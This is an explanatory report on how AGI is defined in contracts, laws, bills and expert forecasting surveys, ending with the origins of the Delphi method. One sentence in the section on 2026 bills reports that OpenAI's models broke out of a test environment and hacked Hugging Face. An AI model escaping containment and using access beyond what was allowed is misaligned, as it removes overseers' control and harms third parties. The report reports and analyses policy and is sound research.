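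In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The panel removed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer certify by itself an event that would end some of Microsoft's rights. But the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, even if panellists were already convinced that AGI had arrived. The companies did not state in their public summary who would choose the panellists. In February 2026 they confirmed that the contractual definition had not changed, but they did not publish it.

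On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge both interpreted this as the end of the AGI clause. The announcement does not mention AGI, but their inference seems safe, because a decision on whether AGI had been reached would change little once the licence and payments had fixed end dates.

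| Version | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | No contractual test made public | Not public | Where Microsoft's licence stopped |
| 2023, reported in 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Not reported | Microsoft's rights |
| October 2025 | An unpublished contractual definition | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to research methods until 2030 at the latest |
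| April 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing; fixed dates took over |

The 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft changed the definition of AGI, the 2025 agreement changed who decides whether it has been reached, and the 2026 amendment removed the contractual consequence of reaching it. OpenAI cited "greater predictability" as the reason for the amendment. Four months later, its president called the launch of GPT-6 Astra the start of the "AGI era". Under the October 2025 terms, it would have mattered to Microsoft whether that statement counted as a declaration of AGI.

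### AGI in American defence law

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced the bill *S. 2604* (2025), which would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. It defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. The words "with the potential to" make this looser than the definitions that researchers use, because a system could qualify before it had matched human performance on any task. Rounds did not specify which humans or which tasks. This would have done little harm in this bill, because the definition only set the scope of the committee's study and nobody's rights depended on whether a particular system was AGI.

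Congress enacted a version of the idea in December 2025 as *Section 1535* of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA, 2025), the yearly law that sets American defence policy. The section renamed the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and kept several references to AGI. It defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that an earlier version of the act contained the "potential to match or exceed" wording.

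Officials can start work without agreeing on a definition of AGI, because the committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. But without a definition, Congress will have no standard for judging whether the committee covered the subject. A Congressional Research Service (2026) summary, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, describes the committee's task as shaping "advanced AI strategy" and never uses the term AGI.

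The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee. Its other members include the vice chiefs of the armed services and the department's chief AI officer. The Secretary of Defense had to establish it by 1 April 2026. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and it closes at the end of 2027. Its duties include forecasting AI progress, assessing what adversaries might do with AGI, and proposing controls that let commanders override an AI system.

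There is little public evidence of what the committee has done. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about it. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), which called the committee "nascent", reports that Banks wanted it to identify China's leading AI figures and study what sabotage of the most advanced models might look like. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, report that he also asked for a briefing within 60 days. They found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set the committee up or that it had met. The act does not require the department to announce either, so this is only weak evidence that neither had happened. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They worry that busy officials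 will hand the work to subordinates, who would draft something acceptable and leave the difficult disagreements for later.

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan offered an amendment to the next year's defence bill that would bring back a definition of AGI. The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains. It lists several dangerous abilities among them, including chemical, biological and nuclear applications, offensive hacking, persuasion, autonomy and self-improvement. It compares systems with experts instead of an unspecified human. Harrigan would also have the Pentagon write its own internal definitions of "tiers" of AGI to guide its intelligence gathering and purchasing. Staff could revise these definitions as the technology changed without returning to Congress. But companies and the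 public might never see them, and they could not serve as a trigger for anyone outside the department.

### Thresholds that avoid the word

Lawmakers who wanted to impose duties on AI companies have generally based those duties on a model's generality, the computing power used to train it, or the harm it could do, rather than on whether it is AGI.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because "significant" and "competently" are vague, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as likely to qualify if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Many modest models meet these criteria, so the Act reserves its heavier duties for models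 with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations.

A chip that sustains $10^{15}$ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform $10^{26}$ operations, and 20,000 such chips would need about 58 days. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector can estimate the total afterwards from the number of chips and the length of the run. Computing power is therefore closer than any test of intelligence to a measurable threshold like the 8 kilograms of plutonium.

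| Law | Threshold | Who decides or advises on changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than $10^{25}$ training operations, or designation by the Commission | The European Commission can change the figure |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A state department advises the legislature each year |
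| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | More than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million in computing costs, or a model distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million | The legislature |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, including that law's revenue test.

The main objection to all these figures is that computing power is only a proxy for ability, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for any given ability each year. After $n$ years, a model trained at a fixed limit $T$ would be as capable as one that originally needed $2^n T$. With a limit of $10^{26}$ operations and $n = 3$, developers could stay within the limit and build a model that used to take $8 \times 10^{26}$. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper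 and a growing number of ordinary companies cross the limit, so a fixed number can become too strict as well as too lax.

Progress can also come in jumps. One commenter on Hernández's post recalls that after OpenAI announced o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, university researchers needed only about four months and less than $5,000 to add similar reasoning to an existing model. A limit on computing power would hardly have captured this gain. New York's rule on distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, was an attempt to close one such gap. The EU takes a broader approach by asking whether a model matches the most advanced models, a standard that changes as the field advances. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the computing threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk. This flexibility makes the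 rule harder to game but gives companies more to dispute in court.

California's revenue test spares small businesses and universities the law's heavier duties, but it would also spare a laboratory with rich investors and few customers, however dangerous its models were. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcome, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Such definitions usually can't be applied until the harm has happened, but this one can, because companies have to assess the risk and publish how they manage it. However, the law mostly requires disclosure. Basumallik and colleagues compare it to the Pentagon's new framework for assessing AI models, for which Congress required procedures but set no standard of performance.

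That framework requires the Pentagon to assess every "major" AI system, meaning one with at least 500 users in the department each year. Systems still in research and testing do not count. Anyone can check the number of users, but Basumallik and colleagues note that the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people, in which case the definition would leave them out.

Rules on dangerous abilities address what lawmakers fear more directly, and they would still work if a small model became dangerous. But they depend on tests, which a developer can run only once the model, or an early version of it, exists. Some rules combine approaches, such as the US Treasury regulations Kraus describes, which restrict American investment in Chinese AI systems if the systems exceed computing thresholds or their makers intend them for uses of concern.

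### Proposals to ban superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the letter. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. These conditions are triggers too, but the letter names no one to decide whether they have been met. A government that adopted them would have to decide how many dissenting scientists a consensus can include.

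Some American legislators have taken up the letter's concern but used a much simpler trigger. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a Senate bill of March 2026, the bill's findings quote the call for a prohibition. The bill itself would prohibit the construction of new AI data centres, which inspectors can easily observe.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used computing power as the threshold in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced a month before the open letter appeared. The bill covers systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), the Energy Department would have 90 days to start a programme to test these systems for dangerous behaviour, and companies that refused to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day.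 The department would also send Congress a yearly recommendation on federal oversight, which postpones the question of a ban or a licensing system until officials have some test results. The blog Chemical Facility Security News (2025) points out that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by penalties would still amount to regulation and would certainly lead to more. The bill provides no new money for this work.

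Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. After that, developers would need approval for each advanced system. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, they would also have to obtain a federal charter and give federal inspectors access to their models, premises and employees.

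The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as a system that exhibits, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Many people would call that AGI. The academics who argue in *Nature* that language models already have human-level intelligence could reasonably conclude that the bill bans those models. The word "match" is hard to reconcile with Casar's promise that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". Press reports give narrower wording: Scripps News describes a system that "exceeds" human performance across most tasks, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also uses "exceeds". Whether the bill includes "match" could determine whether it bans products already on sale.

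The Sanders–Casar phrase about easy modification is better drafting. Under the Millennium Project's definition of AGI, an owner could take a system out of the category by changing its settings. The Sanders–Casar wording would still cover that system, because the owner could easily change the settings back.

The bill's alternative definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Because a system only needs to have this ability, the definition could in principle apply before any harm occurs. But nobody can safely test for the ability directly, so regulators would have to infer it from lesser ones. The sponsors seem to have expected this. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include being able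 to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. These are easier to test for, but they need thresholds, because a language model that plays a bluffing game well can deceive people, and so can many less impressive programs.

People who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction. Some current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The Los Angeles Times article described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

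Other 2026 bills do not define superintelligence. According to Scripps News, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would have independent auditors examine AI companies and let the government step in when a model posed a catastrophic risk. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act's shutdown requirement would have applied to those models whether or not they were AGI.

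On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as far as the law allows, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. A statute's own definition would still govern in court, but the order makes the vocabulary more confusing for the public. People who read that Congress wants to ban superintelligence may now think it wants to ban ordinary AI, such as spam filters.

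### Whether a ban can apply in time

Some campaigners define the AI they want to ban by its result, for example as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernández objects that such a rule applies too late, because only extinction itself would conclusively prove that a system belongs in the category. A law has to prohibit measurable capabilities that appear earlier, such as a system's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or deceive systematically. It should also attach liability to them regardless of intent, as product-safety and export-control laws already do.

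The objection also covers penalties. TsviBT, in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, had asked whether a fuzzy definition is a problem, given how many laws contain one. Hernández answers that courts can misjudge the line between murder and manslaughter without ending civilisation, and that prison discourages people from testing that line. In Hernández's view, an AGI ban would more likely resemble the prohibitions in the EU AI Act, which stop companies from selling or using certain systems but not from developing them, and which are mostly enforced with fines. Companies would treat the fines as a business cost and build up to the limit, as multinationals do with tax. The Sanders–Casar bill, which covers development and threatens executives with prison, meets this part of the objection better than the AI Act does.

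Several readers replied that Hernández was attacking a position few people hold. Many proposed bans are already based on computing power or chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want to stop anyone from privately holding more than eight top-end AI chips. Hernández conceded that the original claim was too broad and described advocates who, when a legislator presses them for specifics, can only repeat that they want to ban whatever leads to extinction. On this view, a slogan can be vague as long as its supporters can give details when asked.

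Precise details do not guarantee a good law. One commenter cited the American ban on assault weapons, which listed models, features and magazine sizes. The commenter thought much of the list concerned how military a gun looked, while equally deadly hunting rifles remained legal. The comparison with nuclear weapons also has weaknesses. Physicists know how much plutonium a bomb needs, and they learned it without setting one off. No one knows the equivalent figure for AGI, and a reader pointed out that the experiments to find it might create AGI. Nuclear limits also hold partly because powerful states enforce them with sanctions and air strikes, and better drafting would not provide that enforcement.

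Another reply is that, because nobody can locate the line, the first definition should be deliberately too broad, and regulators can narrow it as they learn more. Waiting for a better definition uses up the time in which a ban could still work and gives the industry longer to organise against one. In the meantime, the broad definition would restrict harmless research, and Hernández doubts that governments would accept that. The most extreme form of the proposal would treat every system as AGI unless its makers could show that it could not become dangerous, for instance because they had trained it only on protein structures. A critic objected that, by the same reasoning, a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon until someone proved otherwise. Still, medicines regulators work in roughly this way, although they bar companies from selling untested pills rather than classifying the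 pills as poisons.

A commenter who works in Tokyo questioned the need for bright lines. According to the commenter, Japan's tax authority keeps its rules somewhat ambiguous and punishes companies that obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. It also publishes detailed answers to companies' questions and stands by them unless someone exploits a loophole in them in bad faith. An AI regulator could do the same. That would make a ban harder to game, but it puts great trust in the regulator's judgment, and Hernández expects companies to move their riskiest projects to countries with less demanding regulators.

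*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, responds to Andrea Miotti's earlier call in the magazine for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. It describes the runaway AI that Miotti fears as a familiar science-fiction plot, but accepts that advanced AI deserves suitable regulation. States sometimes prohibit a danger before it becomes real. In 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons, which no army had yet used in battle. The drafters of that ban had an advantage, however, because they could describe the device and the injury it would cause.

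## How the wording of a definition changes expert forecasts

Since the early 2010s, researchers have repeatedly asked AI experts when machines will match or outperform people. The answers range from next year to the next century. A surprising amount of this spread comes from how the question describes the machine, though experts also disagree about the technology.

### Every task and every occupation

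Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, including NeurIPS. In October 2023 they wrote to 18,459 working email addresses, offering $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 responses (15%). They kept the invitation vague about the subject so that people with strong views on AI would not be more likely to reply.

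They described human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", and an occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". In both versions, they told respondents to set aside work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

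The survey assigned questions at random, so the 1,714 people who answered about tasks should have resembled the 774 who answered about occupations. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged forecast for machines doing every task reached a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of occupations, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116.

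These answers are hard to reconcile. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should then come no later than machines that do every task, and for any year $y$

$$P(\text{every occupation by } y) \;\geq\; P(\text{every task by } y).$$

The 50% date for occupations should therefore have been 2047 or earlier, but it was 69 years later. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

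Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or guessed when employers would really replace their staff, despite being told not to. Because the experiment compares two whole blocks of questions, it can't show how much of the gap comes from the words "task" and "occupation" alone.

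A second, cleaner experiment in the same survey kept the definition the same and varied how the question was asked. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until each. The other half received fixed numbers of years and gave the probabilities. For machines that do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away under the first method and 34 years away under the second, or roughly 2040 against 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, and the much-quoted date of 2047 is a compromise between them.

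Respondents gave these dates about seven months after GPT-4 was released, so the dates are now outdated. The gaps between them are still useful to anyone writing a questionnaire.

### Forecasts from 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the answers the institute's standing panel gave between 20 April and 11 May. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The report defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so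 the standard won't rise as they get better tools.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median date of 2050 applies only if that happens, so journalists can easily misquote it. For superforecasters the conditional date was 2047. Someone who held the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional probability of $0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5\%$. Since the experts' conditional forecast passes 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, that person would reach an overall chance of 50% in about 2057. A footnote on the same page adds to the confusion by using a different standard, describing AGI as a system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

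In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave much earlier dates for different milestones. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development. One milestone is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters think this will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

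| Who answered | When | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit | Median 2050, if most of the panel agree before 2100 that it exists |
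| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | A company prefers automated researchers to the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

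The difference in milestones explains part of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts. An automated researcher doesn't have to be able to do a lawyer's job or be available to buy. But the last row of the table describes a machine at least as capable as the institute's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues still expect it decades sooner. The institute's rules on price and commercial release might account for a few years of that gap, and most of the rest must come from differences in who answered and when.

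### Wording, respondents and timing

Measuring the effect of wording alone requires keeping the respondents and the date the same. Random assignment does this best, but forecasting sites provide a rougher version. Metaculus has had two AGI questions open for years. In late October 2025, its forecasters expected the first "weakly general" system in October 2027, in answer to Anthony's 2020 question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The forecast for the first "general" system, which has to meet a harder checklist, was June 2033, more than five years later. About 1,700 people had answered one question and 1,800 the other, and many had probably answered both.

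*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in Grace's series, warned that earlier surveys often used less demanding definitions and so, other things being equal, should predict earlier dates. For example, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2014) asked when machines would be able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

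Wording is rarely the only difference between surveys, because organisers also choose whom to ask. Of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom, 72 had attended a conference on AGI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 64% of the delegates at that conference completed the survey, against 31% of everyone invited, and that they typically predicted earlier dates. In Grace's 2023 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years sooner than the others did, but widening the survey from two publication venues to six made little difference.

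Superforecasters and AI experts have also given different dates for the same wording, but neither group's date was consistently later, so knowing which group answered would not have shown which way to correct it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a 2022 tournament in which the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. In the institute's 2026 survey, the superforecasters' date was three years earlier than the experts'.

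The effect of timing is clearest when researchers resurvey the same people. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), recontacted respondents from 2016 and found that the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. Forecasts then moved earlier, with Grace's figure at 2060 in 2022 and 2047 fourteen months later. The institute also repeated a question from 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which electricity is level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

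Evidence can also go out of date while a survey is still open. The institute asked its experts to forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, compared with a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the AI evaluation organisation METR added a new Anthropic model to its measurements, at 3.1 hours.

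A METR report also did the most to bring forward the AI Futures Project's dates. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even under the project's most aggressive model, the chance of such an acceleration had been below 4%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the automated researcher soonest, had at that time given it even odds of arriving before 2029. Wording played no part in this shift, since the forecasters and the milestone were the same. However, Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was for an "Automated Coder", which concerns software engineers and not researchers. It is therefore not comparable with the 2027 date given in November, which was for a different system.

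Forecasters also disagree after seeing the same new evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considered the same METR report and the same milestones, and put the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 a little below half. A group's average forecast can change because its members changed, even if nobody changed their mind, so *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individuals.

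### How forecasting sites decide that AGI has arrived

A question on a forecasting site needs a resolution rule that defines what counts as the event and who decides that it has happened. The Metaculus rule for "general AI" includes more than the model car and the long Turing test. According to Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must average 90% on a large test of academic knowledge, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also be "unified" rather than a bundle of specialised programs, so it should be able to explain its answers or report on its progress while it assembles the car.

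The rule allows the question to be resolved in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that does everything on the list, or its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it would. Failing those, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. Accepting a developers' statement is quick, but the developers have the most to gain from the announcement. OpenAI and Microsoft dropped self-certification from their contract in 2025 for much the same reason.

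The checklist leaves out price, reliability over weeks of work and whether anyone uses the system, so a company could meet it with a system too expensive to replace any worker. The robotics condition, by contrast, is too strict. Forecasting AI Futures' *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of forecasting sites in early 2025, argues that AI might master every intellectual task well before it can build the car, so the question could stay open long after most people would say AGI had arrived. At that time, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was about mid-2030. Manifold's traders, using a looser definition based only on intellectual tasks, put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 47%.

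A chatbot can fail a Turing test for reasons that have little to do with its capability. Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and a stock refusal can reveal that the judge is talking to a machine. To avoid this, somebody would have to build a version meant to pass as human. Tests named in forecasting questions can also become unusable. The "weakly general" question refers to the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, has closed with the result "Ambiguous".

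Other sites avoid testing the machine. In early 2025 the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket ran questions on whether OpenAI would announce that year that it had achieved AGI. Traders put the chance at 24% on Kalshi and 27% on Polymarket, while Manifold's traders put the chance of AGI itself at only 14%. An announcement is easy to verify, but a company may make one for publicity. Even the rules for simple political questions can be unclear. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* quotes the rules of a market on whether Iran's leader would be out of power, which cover his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", and asks whether half an hour stuck in a lift would count. Kalshi leaves such decisions to a staff member with good judgement.

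The Forecasting Research Institute lets a majority of its panel decide whether AGI exists. This avoids a rigid checklist, but panellists must predict their colleagues' future opinions, and readers may mistake the result for a forecast about machines. The institute previously revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, after critics found an error in how it had handled another question framed as a prediction of the panel's judgement.

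### What a definition does to a list of governance issues

Panellists who rank governance issues may never be asked when they expect AGI, but most will have a date in mind, and it can affect their scores. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven AI scenarios, including false information and authoritarian control, deserved over the next thirty years, a period ending in 2053. They acknowledge that the answers mix how bad a scenario would be with how likely it is, and that the data cannot separate the two. A respondent who expected machines to master every task by 2047 would count the consequences as falling within that period, while one who thought instead about machines mastering every occupation, and expected that by 2116, would leave them out and could give the same issue a lower score without being any less worried about it.

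How a questionnaire describes an issue also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked one random group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This event is narrower, so it can't be more probable, yet the median was 10%. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. If so, a panel might rate "loss of control over self-improving AI" above a broader issue that includes it. But adding work on bias to the survey's examples of AI safety research made no significant difference to how strongly people wanted society to prioritise such research.

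A definition also affects which issues look relevant. A panellist who has the AI Futures Project's automated researcher in mind will think first about what companies do with unreleased models and whether rivals can steal them. Lifland and colleagues raise that danger, and call for a pause followed by an international agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition directs attention to jobs and wages, and it excludes models that a laboratory keeps to itself. A panellist who applied it literally could rate laboratory inspections low simply because they would happen before AGI, as defined, existed. The Millennium Project's definition includes autonomy and the ability to edit code, which brings control to mind.

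The expected arrival date of AGI also affects which remedies would work best. The ten-year treaty process that the Millennium Project envisages could finish in time for an AGI that arrives in 2050, but emergency powers over a handful of companies would be far more useful if AGI arrives in 2027.

A panel organiser can reduce these effects by specifying which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort a definition refers to, which Aguilera Briones calls its hidden parameters. The organiser can also ask each panellist when they expect a system that meets the definition, to check whether people who rate an issue as urgent simply expect AGI sooner. The strongest check is to split the panel at random and give each half a different definition, but that takes a lot of people. The 55 leaders in the first phase of the Millennium Project's study would have made groups of 27 and 28,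 too small to detect anything except a very large difference.

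## How a Delphi study works

The Delphi method was first used on a question about nuclear war. In a Delphi study, panellists see one another's answers and reasons before they answer again. This gives them a chance to find out whether they have been picturing different machines or different dates.

### Origins at RAND

In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, and the organisers interviewed them after the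 first and third to learn how they had reached their numbers. Brown (1968) reports in *Delphi Process* that the largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about three times the smallest at the end. Nobody had a true figure to compare the estimates with, so the experiment could not show whether they had become more accurate.

RAND did not release the results until 1962. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) was the first journal article on Delphi, according to Khodyakov (2023). It gave the method's aim as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. Daye (2018), who went through RAND's reports and archives, found that Delphi's inventors kept changing its design between 1948 and 1968.

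Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) made Delphi popular. The study's 82 respondents, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, forecast developments up to fifty years ahead in six fields, including automation, space travel and the prevention of war. Each field had its own panel, which answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

### What each feature is for

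Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three things that go wrong in meetings. The person who talks most sways the group, although how much people talk has very little to do with what they know. Much of the discussion is what Dalkey calls noise, because it serves the interests of individuals or factions. Members also feel pressure to agree. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, define Delphi by four features, each of which should reduce at least one of these problems.

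| Feature | What happens | Bias it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Panellists answer a questionnaire privately, and nobody else on the panel learns who gave which answer | Deference to senior, forceful or talkative people |
| Repeated rounds | Panellists answer the same questions again and may change their minds | Reluctance to drop an opinion once others have heard it |
| Controlled feedback | Between rounds, the organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, ideally with reasons | Irrelevant talk, and too much attention to the loudest views |
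| Statistical summary | The organiser takes the average of the final answers as the group's answer | Pressure to settle on one answer, since dissenters still count |

The average is usually the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The organiser normally also reports the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. The middle half of the answers lies between them, and the width of that range shows how much the panel disagrees.

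Anonymity also has a drawback, since panellists never have to defend a careless answer under their own names. The classic procedure partly makes up for this by requiring a reason from anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers.

### One item from start to finish

Gordon and Helmer's panel on scientific breakthroughs, for example, began with an open-ended questionnaire. It asked the panellists to name inventions and discoveries that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The organisers condensed the replies into 49 items, including the control of hereditary defects by chemically altering genes.

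In the second questionnaire, the panellists gave the probability that each item would be achieved in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these figures to work out the year by which each panellist thought the item had an even chance of being achieved. The median year for hereditary defects was 1993, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 1982 and 2033.

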